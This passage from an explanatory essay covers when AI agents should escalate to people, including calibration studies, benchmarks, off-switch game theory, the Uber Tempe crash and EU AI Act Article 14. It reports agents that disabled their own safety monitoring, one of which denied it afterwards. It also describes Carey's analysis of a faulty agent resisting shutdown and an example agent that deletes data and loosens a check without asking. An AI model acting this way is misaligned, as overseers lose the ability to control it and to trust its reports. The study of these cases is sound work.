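| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite value |

The last column is calculated from the cost rule. If the threshold is 1 − c_a/c_w, one mistake is as bad as 1/(1 − threshold) questions. A threshold over 100% means the line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the hint is perfectly reliable.

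None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers hadn't yet told the models how bad a mistake or a question would be. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would probably not notice that it had gone from an agent that treats a mistake as eleven times as bad as a question to one that treats it as twice as bad. Size doesn't predict how cautious a model will be, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious. The thresholds are rough summaries, because some models escalated more often at a higher accuracy than at a lower one, which a straight line can't show.

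### Overconfidence

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint to find out each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a hint and 30% when the hint gives an accuracy of 85%, they infer that the model's estimate of its own accuracy is 85%.

By this measure, the models overestimated themselves in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Their average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, but their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. This can do a lot of harm when mistakes are serious. If a mistake is as bad as asking 20 questions, an agent should act without asking only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. An agent that believes it is right 97% of the time, but is actually right 78% of the time, will act without asking. On average, this is as bad as asking 4.4 questions per case, when the agent could have asked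 just one.

An average can also hide errors that cancel out. GPT-5-mini's overall self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of comments. It would ask too often about those applications and too rarely about those comments, though its total number of questions might look about right.

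The method infers a belief from behaviour, which is a weakness. A model may escalate less without the hint only because nothing in the prompt mentions the possibility of error. But the reason it didn't ask makes little difference to the people affected by its mistakes.

### Telling a model the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for asking a question, which makes 75% the best threshold. They counted how often each model made the choice with the lower expected penalty, with and without extra reasoning before it answered.

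| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs hardly helped the Qwen model unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning without stated costs made its predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so its choices were no better overall.

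Fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples) worked much better. Each example included a calculation that used the accuracy from the hint to get the error rate, multiplied that rate by the penalty for a mistake, and compared the result with the penalty for asking a question. Afterwards the Qwen model made almost no errors, even on the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of its training.

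But without the hint, the model chose correctly only about 84% of the time, and only 48% to 68% of the time when the penalty for a mistake was four questions. It made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. It had learned to apply the rule without learning how likely it was to be right.

The shop's agent has no figure for how likely it is to be right about a column. A developer could roughly estimate this by recording how often the agent's earlier actions of the same type were wrong. That would require many past migrations, and it wouldn't help much with an unusual one.

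### Gaps that appear only during the work

An agent on a long task may find out halfway through that it lacks something it needs. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which the data company Scale AI released in April 2026, tests whether the agent then asks. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks from existing tests, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and created 1,131 gaps in them, usually three to five per task. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

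An agent can't find most of these gaps by reading the task description. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the description of the database tasks, its questions covered 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had access to the database. A round of clarifying questions before the work starts would miss most of them.

The agent sends its questions to a simulated person. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question".

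Two figures describe how well the agent asks. Precision is the share of its questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about. The benchmark combines them into a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This formula gives a low score to an agent that does badly on either precision or recall. Suppose an agent asks 50 questions and covers four of a task's five gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. The ordinary average of the two is 44%, but the agent's Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

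The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing information supplied and then with only the option to ask for it.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved with the option to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Database queries* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
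| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| *Software engineering* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

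Much of the sharp fall in solved tasks comes from the benchmark's rule that an agent must resolve every gap in a task to pass it. A database task has four gaps on average. If an agent finds each with a probability of 61%, independently of the others, it finds all four in 0.61^4, or about 14%, of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 39%, which is about what one would expect at that rate, so recall is the more informative figure. In real work, an agent that resolves three gaps out of four may still have done something useful, although one bad assumption can ruin all the work that depends on it.

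Trinh and colleagues also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures by cause. The GPT models mostly acted on a wrong belief and seldom noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed often. In 45% of what the researchers call its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. This failure may be easier to fix from outside, because a separate program could look for such statements and pause the agent, which it couldn't do when the agent never noticed the gap.

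### Training agents to ask, and newer models

Agents can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, by rewarding it 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and penalizing it 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it received a further reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Scale AI reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks, and that a model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks. The researchers tested the model on only 30 tasks of each type, but the improvement on software tasks after training only on databases suggests that the model learned more than a list of things to ask about databases.

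The size of the rewards also affects how freely the agent asks. If only the reward and penalty for the question itself are counted, asking raises the agent's expected reward when the question has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. Finding one of about four gaps also adds roughly a quarter of a point at the end, which lowers the break-even chance to about 15%. An agent trained this way could learn to ask even when five out of six questions would be useless. That may suit a user with one agent and plenty of time, but a busier user could soon develop alarm fatigue. A developer could raise the penalty to match how busy the users are.

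Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The margins of error are over four points, so the order of these three means little. GPT 6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3%. The ranking appears to count tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, as the paper does. If so, by the same arithmetic as above, a score of 80% corresponds to finding roughly four in five gaps.

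These scores may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 24% of all tasks in the paper, so the test or its setup has probably changed. Two thirds of the tasks are public, and newer models may have seen them in training. Progress has also been uneven, with GPT 5.6 Sol scoring 32% and GPT 5.5 scoring 40%. Nearly all the scores come from SWE-agent, a program that runs a model and gives it tools. Trinh, Luu and colleagues mention in a follow-up that complete agents such as Claude Code and Codex have appeared since, and the same model may ask more or less often in those.

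### A simulated person who always knows

The simulated person in HiL-Bench has the correct answer for every gap, replies at once and never gets tired, so h is always 1 in the corrected cost rule. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent asks, but not whether it can usefully consult someone who has lost track of the work.

It also gives no credit for a briefing. An agent that asks how short a "quick" pit stop is gets the number, whether or not it explains what depends on the answer. The shop's user needs much more than a bare question. If the agent asked whether 800 region codes in an unexpected format were acceptable, it would score well for finding the gap, but the user might have no idea what the codes were for.

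Real people give much less complete answers than simulated users. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) describes a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which a person holds facts that are missing from the agent's request and records. Nineteen people took part in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. The participants in these cases were reacting to a plan, so a sharper question might have drawn out more, but the difference is large enough to cast doubt on any test that relies on simulated users.

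The agents were also poor at telling which facts they needed. Zhou included facts that sounded relevant but didn't change the best plan. Across four leading models, the agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. The study is small and still in progress, but Zhou used the sessions to build a simulated person whose replies resemble real ones more closely, which offers a way to improve the tests. Using it in HiL-Bench would show how much of the newer models' progress remains when the answers they receive are incomplete.

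### Several agents and one person

In both benchmarks, each agent has its own person to ask. When one person runs several agents at once, every question delays the others, much as in the robotaxi backlog. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation mathematically. Each agent lacks one fact. In each period it can search existing records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question and carry on while the question is pending. The person is available only in some periods and answers one question at a time. The model assigns a penalty to delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

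Searching becomes less promising with each failure, because a failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't on record at all. Let m be the chance that it is on record and α the chance that a single search finds it if it is. After k failed searches,

chance that the next search succeeds = m × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − m + m × (1 − α)^k).

Suppose m is 60% and α is 50%. Out of 100 tasks, 60 have the answer on record, and the first search finds 30 of those answers, so it succeeds on 30% of all the tasks. That leaves 70 tasks, of which 30 have the answer on record. The second search finds 15 of these, or 21% of the 70. The third finds 7.5 of the remaining 55, or 14%.

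How long the agent should search before asking depends on how disruptive a question is. In one example with these chances, it should ask at once if an interruption is no worse than one and a half periods of delay, but only after three failed searches if an interruption is as bad as eight periods.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can have more reason to ask right away than an idle one. It can do that work while it waits for a reply, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from the work. An agent with nothing else to do wastes its time while it waits, so it may as well search first.

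In one of their settings, the answer is on record half the time, a single search settles whether it is, and the person is available in half of all periods. A search costs 0.1, while each period of delay, each interruption and each answer costs 1. The average total costs are then as follows, with the first row worked out here from their model:

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
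| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent that asks first still searches if the person is away, and withdraws its question if it finds the answer. Asking first saves very little, but it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A manager who judged agents by how rarely they ask would therefore sometimes prefer the worse one. In the shop, the agent should send its question about the column while it still has the order records to move.

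A person with several questions waiting also has to choose which to answer first. The obvious method is to give each question a score, for example for its urgency, and start with the highest. Wang and colleagues prove that no score calculated from each task separately always gives the best order. Their example has three tasks:

- Task A is urgent, and its answer is on record with a probability of 75%.
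- Task B is a quarter as urgent, and its answer is on record with a probability of only 10%.
- Task C is half as urgent as B, and only the person can supply its answer.

With just A and B, the person should answer A first, because delaying B does little harm. If C is there too, they should answer B first and let A's agent search, because that search will probably succeed and leave them free for C. No fixed score can rank A and B correctly in both cases, because their order reverses even though neither has changed.

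Wang and colleagues propose a policy that accounts for such effects one pair of tasks at a time. For each pair, it calculates how much more the two tasks cost when they share a person than when each has its own, and it adds these amounts to the estimated cost of each possible decision. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

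Most of that saving comes from how each agent chooses between searching and asking, not from coordination. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that makes this choice for each agent but ignores the competition for the person's time. The full policy beat it by only 1.1% on average with three or four tasks, but by 12% with 48. Someone with a handful of agents would gain most from agents that each decide sensibly when to ask, and a central system for sorting questions starts to matter with dozens of agents.

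In a small trial with real language models choosing suppliers, the policy saved 11% compared with the one without coordination when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive. The trial had only ten sets of tasks per setting, and the savings varied widely from set to set. When the person was always available, coordination saved little or nothing.

The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that an agent never acts on a guess. Current practice is far from this, as Zhou's participants and the GPT models in HiL-Bench show. A system based on this model would treat an agent that silently guesses as having no question to ask, and would give the person's time to other agents.

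### When the person sees less than the agent

The person in Wang's model always knows the answer. But an agent asking for approval often knows more about the action than the person does, so it is less obvious that the person should decide.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives a formal reason for an agent to let a person stop it. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and leave the decision to a human. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the human, and only the human knows which. Acting at once and switching off are each worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 5 on average, because the human allows the action only when it is good. So a robot has a reason to wait when its goal is to do what the human wants and it is unsure what that is.

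This argument relies on the human knowing everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their main example, a user wants an agent to delete some files. The user knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent doesn't. The agent knows whether the deletion code it has obtained works on the old version or the new one, and the user doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

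| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. Suppose the agent always asks for approval without saying which code it has. A user with version 1.0 refuses, because approving would be worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 approves, because that would be worth +2. The average result is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.

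Now suppose the agent runs the old code without asking but asks about the new code. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. The agent does better by sometimes not asking, even though its goals exactly match the user's and the user makes no mistakes.

The best result comes from sharing information. If the agent says which code it has, the user approves only the two good combinations, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4, or 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if it can tell the user everything it has observed. Likewise, if the user can tell the agent everything they know, the agent can decide alone without loss, and in this example it also averages 2.

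So a request for approval without context gives the worst result of the four. The agent could explain the code, but asking "Which version do you have?" works just as well, and the user can answer without learning about the code. Before asking for approval, an agent should check whether a single fact from the user would settle the matter. In the shop, it could ask which reports use the old customer table.

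A partial explanation has less predictable effects. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which an agent that can send a slightly longer message should defer less often, because deferring also conveys information. In the file example, a user who knows the agent's policy can tell from the question alone that the code must be the new type. Changing what the agent can say also changes which cases it should signal by asking.

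These results assume that asking carries no penalty, that there is only one decision and that the user is perfectly rational. A penalty for asking would presumably give the agent still more reason to act alone. Garber and colleagues say it is an open question how often their stranger examples arise in practice.

### When the agent is wrong about its goals or its permission

An agent that skips a question because it thinks it knows better needs to be right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the case for deference in the original game fails when the agent's goals or beliefs contain an error, which is when people most need to be able to stop it.

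In Carey's example, a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, and a safe action is always worth 1. The agent has a 10% chance of having a sign error in its goals that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty agent expects at least 2 from the risky action, so it takes that action whatever the person says. In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. These cases alone lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from all the others.

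Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. The agent treats an order to stop as evidence about what the person wants, and with the sign error, no such evidence can make stopping look better. If the designers hard-code the shutdown, the person can order the safe action and switch the agent off if it disobeys. The average result is then 0.9. A faulty agent may still avoid the switch if it can find a way. Carey argues for shutdown mechanisms that depend on one small, verified part of the system working, rather than on all of the agent's goals and beliefs being correct.

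The same problem affects any agent that decides for itself when to ask. An overconfident agent decides that a question isn't worth the user's time just when it is mistaken. The mistake may be less extreme than a reversed goal, such as a misunderstanding of what the agent has permission to do.

OpenAI reported two incidents of this type in October 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, an agent considered whether to leave safety monitoring in place, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One agent later denied having done so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet, and two incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. But the agents apparently noticed that there was a decision to make, which is what HiL-Bench rewards, and still made it themselves.

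A fixed rule, like the "ask" rules in Claude Code, is therefore safer than the agent's own judgment for actions such as switching off monitoring or deleting customer records. But such rules cover only the actions that someone thought to list. A rule about deletions would have stopped the shop's agent before it deleted the column, but would have let it loosen the format check.

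## The Tempe crash and the law on human oversight

Uber programmed its test cars to leave emergencies to the person in the driver's seat. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company. The most detailed account of the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

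### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's driving software. Uber wanted the software to eventually drive mapped routes without help, but it was still in development, so the operator had to watch the road constantly, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The car was traveling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
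|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she is standing still or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
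| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, too close to steer around, and starts a one-second wait | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. After each change it treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement, so it could not work out that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

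### Why the operator got no useful warning

Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so its software delayed braking for one second whenever avoiding a crash would take more than 7 m/s² of braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could still avoid the crash afterwards, it braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

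The alert therefore came 0.2 seconds before impact, while even the fastest group in the takeover studies needed 0.69 seconds on average to take control. Vasquez was already looking at the road by then, so the alert gave her no new information.

The one-second wait may have cost Herzberg her life. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away from her when the wait began. Police found that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. From 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s, it needed

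19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

An earlier alert might also have been enough. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If it had warned her 4.2 seconds before impact, when it reclassified Herzberg for the second time, the same reaction time would have left her 1.2 seconds to brake. But an alert at every reclassification might have sounded so often that operators learned to ignore it, as nurses do with monitor alarms.

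### What Uber had decided beforehand

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car's automatic braking prevented a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, engineers made the two systems work together, partly by changing the frequency of Uber's radars.

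About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from each car, who had recorded unusual events on a laptop. A simpler tablet let the remaining operator do this too, and Uber could put more cars on the road with the same staff. But the remaining operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague to notice a hazard or see them using a phone.

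Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment, there would have been about a one-in-three chance that nobody was watching the road. With a second operator who looked away just as often, but independently, the chance would have been 0.34², or about 12%. A second operator would probably also have discouraged her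 from using a phone.

When Uber resumed testing, each car had two operators and a camera that alerted them and their supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also removed the one-second wait and let the software brake to soften an impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg.

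### The legal outcome

The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no reasons in her one-page letter, but she said the video of the collision probably misrepresented what happened and recommended that an expert work out what the operator should have been able to see. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019).

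Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that she was looking at work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB had concluded that her personal phone distracted her, and because she pleaded guilty, no trial resolved the disagreement.

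The NTSB doesn't assign legal blame, but it must state a probable cause, and it named Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. A critic on the website Visual Expert objects that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own emphasis on how badly people monitor automation. The two are in tension but don't quite contradict each other, because a person can fail to attempt a task that most people couldn't do reliably.

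### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology, which appears faultless, and harms the operator.

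One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News reports blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians largely escaped blame because they could not have known about the software fault, and investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer by the time the press reported them. She concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a widely reported accident.

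Tempe fits this pattern. Television stations repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down, and press coverage soon treated her as the cause. Tempe's police chief said early on that Uber was probably not at fault. People other than Vasquez had chosen to hold back the brakes, switch off Volvo's system and remove the second operator, yet none of them faced a criminal charge.

But Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition allows. She could take over at any moment by braking or steering. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misleading instruments, she had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Vasquez therefore deserved some of the blame, though the concept of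 a moral crumple zone explains why she got so much of it.

### The case for holding the operator responsible

Prosecutor Tiffany Brady argued in court that watching the road was Vasquez's only job, NHPR reported. Uber paid her to do it and banned phones. Its three-week training covered jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Vasquez had had time to sleep, and police found no sign that drugs or alcohol had impaired her.

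Vasquez's conduct also differs from the gradual loss of attention that Bainbridge described in people who monitor machines. Her phone began streaming the show before the car reached the public road, so boredom on that trip can't explain the streaming, though boredom from the 73 earlier trips might. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, blamed complacency after so many successful runs, but he also stressed that she knew the rule about phones.

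An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, and Volvo's automatic braking would have prevented it in most of the simulations. When either of two parties could have prevented a death, both can be at fault, as Vasquez and Uber were here. This supports convicting Vasquez, but it is a poor argument for convicting only her. Uber knew from its own recordings that some operators used their phones, so it could have expected that one of them would eventually be looking away in an emergency. Polk's letter doesn't explain why this fell short of a crime.

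Overseers may also see their responsibility differently from the people who later judge them. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment involving a drone crash. Compared with participants who had a meaningful choice, those who had none felt that they knew less and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. If this holds outside the experiment, an employer can't count on the threat of blame to make a nominal overseer careful.

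### When oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that requiring a human overseer can make things worse. According to Green, most research shows that people can't reliably correct algorithms, so rules that depend on them to do so have little basis in evidence. He argues that such rules also give governments a false sense of security about adopting algorithms and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm the algorithms cause.

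Suppose a welfare office is considering an algorithm that wrongly rejects one applicant in ten. The office would not let it decide alone, but may accept it if a caseworker has to approve each decision, on the assumption that the caseworker will catch the errors. If the caseworker catches only a tenth of them, 9% of applicants are still wrongly rejected, with the caseworker's approval. The office has then bought an algorithm it would otherwise have turned down, because of a requirement that prevents few of the algorithm's errors.

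Green writes about government decisions, but Arizona's rules for test cars had a similar effect. A company that tested cars with nobody inside had to confirm in writing that they could reach a reasonably safe state if the system failed. A company with an operator in the car had to confirm only what applied to ordinary vehicles. Uber always had an operator on board, so it submitted no statement before or during its tests in Tempe. Vasquez's presence allowed Uber to rely on her in place of emergency braking, and it meant that Arizona didn't ask whether the car could operate safely without her.

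Green would replace such rules with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then get to review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

One reply to his argument is that how well people oversee machines depends heavily on the conditions. Yan's participants, who got few, clear prompts, did far better than Anthropic's testers in long sessions. A law could require the better conditions instead of abandoning human oversight. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, also accepts that overseers are often unreliable. He proposes building distrust of them into the institutions, for example by making them justify their decisions or decide collectively.

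Another reply is that overseers do more than catch errors. A caseworker can listen to an applicant whose circumstances don't fit the form, and can be someone to appeal to. This benefits applicants even if the caseworker is no more accurate than the algorithm, but not if the caseworker signs everything.

The replies show that human oversight can be worth having, which Green's own proposal allows for. They don't justify Arizona's approach, which exempted the company from other safety requirements simply because a person was present. Green's criticism applies to laws that require an overseer without requiring that the oversight work.

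### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to require effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Most of the article's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed.

| Provision | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | The provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. |
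| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. |
| 14(3) | Oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The provider builds them in, or specifies them for the organisation that uses the system. |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour. |
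| 14(4)(b) | They must be able to remain aware of automation bias. |
| 14(4)(c) | They must be able to interpret its output correctly. |
| 14(4)(d) | They must be able to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. |
| 14(4)(e) | They must be able to intervene, or stop it with a button or similar means so that it halts in a safe state. |
| 14(5) | Before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must verify it separately. Some police, border and asylum uses can be exempt. |

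The abilities listed in Article 14(4) need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The provision on automation bias seems the weakest. It requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions don't prevent it. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. Requiring two people to verify a biometric match may help less than it appears to, because they also found the bias in teams as well as individuals.

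The word "effectively" in the first paragraph of Article 14 is more demanding. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but a regulator could reasonably ask a provider for evidence that they catch some. It is too early to tell whether regulators will, because the duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

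Article 14 would not apply to Uber's car or to the shop's agent from the first section, because the EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle law and moving a shop's customer records is not a high-risk use. The article is still a useful checklist. Uber's car would do fairly well on overriding and stopping, because any touch of the brake or wheel returned control to the operator. It would do badly on monitoring for anomalies, because although the tablet showed the route and the car's movement, Vasquez had no indication that the software kept changing its classification of an object ahead.

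The shop's agent has a different problem with 14(4)(d) and (e), because the user can't reverse a permanent deletion and stopping the agent halfway through may leave the two databases inconsistent. When an agent takes actions itself, overriding it helps only if the user can do so before it acts, and a stop button helps only if the designers have worked out where the agent can safely stop.

### Two accounts of adequate oversight

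Philosophers have tried to define what the law leaves vague. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The "tracing" condition requires its actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

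Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system at every moment. A lift can be under meaningful human control with nobody in the machine room, if it reliably does what its designers and owners have good reason to want and someone is accountable for it. Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had good reason to want it to avoid pedestrians wherever they crossed, but its software made no allowance for people away from crosswalks. Tracing is less clear, because it could lead to Vasquez or to the engineers and managers who knew about the one-second wait and chose to rely on her. The account makes it natural to consider the engineers and managers too, but it provides no way to divide the blame.

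Sterz and colleagues ask a narrower question in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), namely what makes a particular overseer effective. They give four conditions, all of them necessary:

- Causal power is the ability to influence the system and its effects in the relevant ways.
- Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) spells out as the system, its state, the possible interventions and their consequences.
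- Self-control is the ability to decide and act for oneself, including keeping one's attention on the task.
- Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role, such as being willing to make the effort to reduce a risk.

How fully an overseer must meet each condition depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues also relate the conditions to moral responsibility, so the conditions are useful for judging blame as well as design.

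The table applies them to Vasquez and to a user whose coding agent asks for approval of a command they have never seen before.

| Condition | Tempe operator | User approving an unfamiliar command |
|---|---|---|
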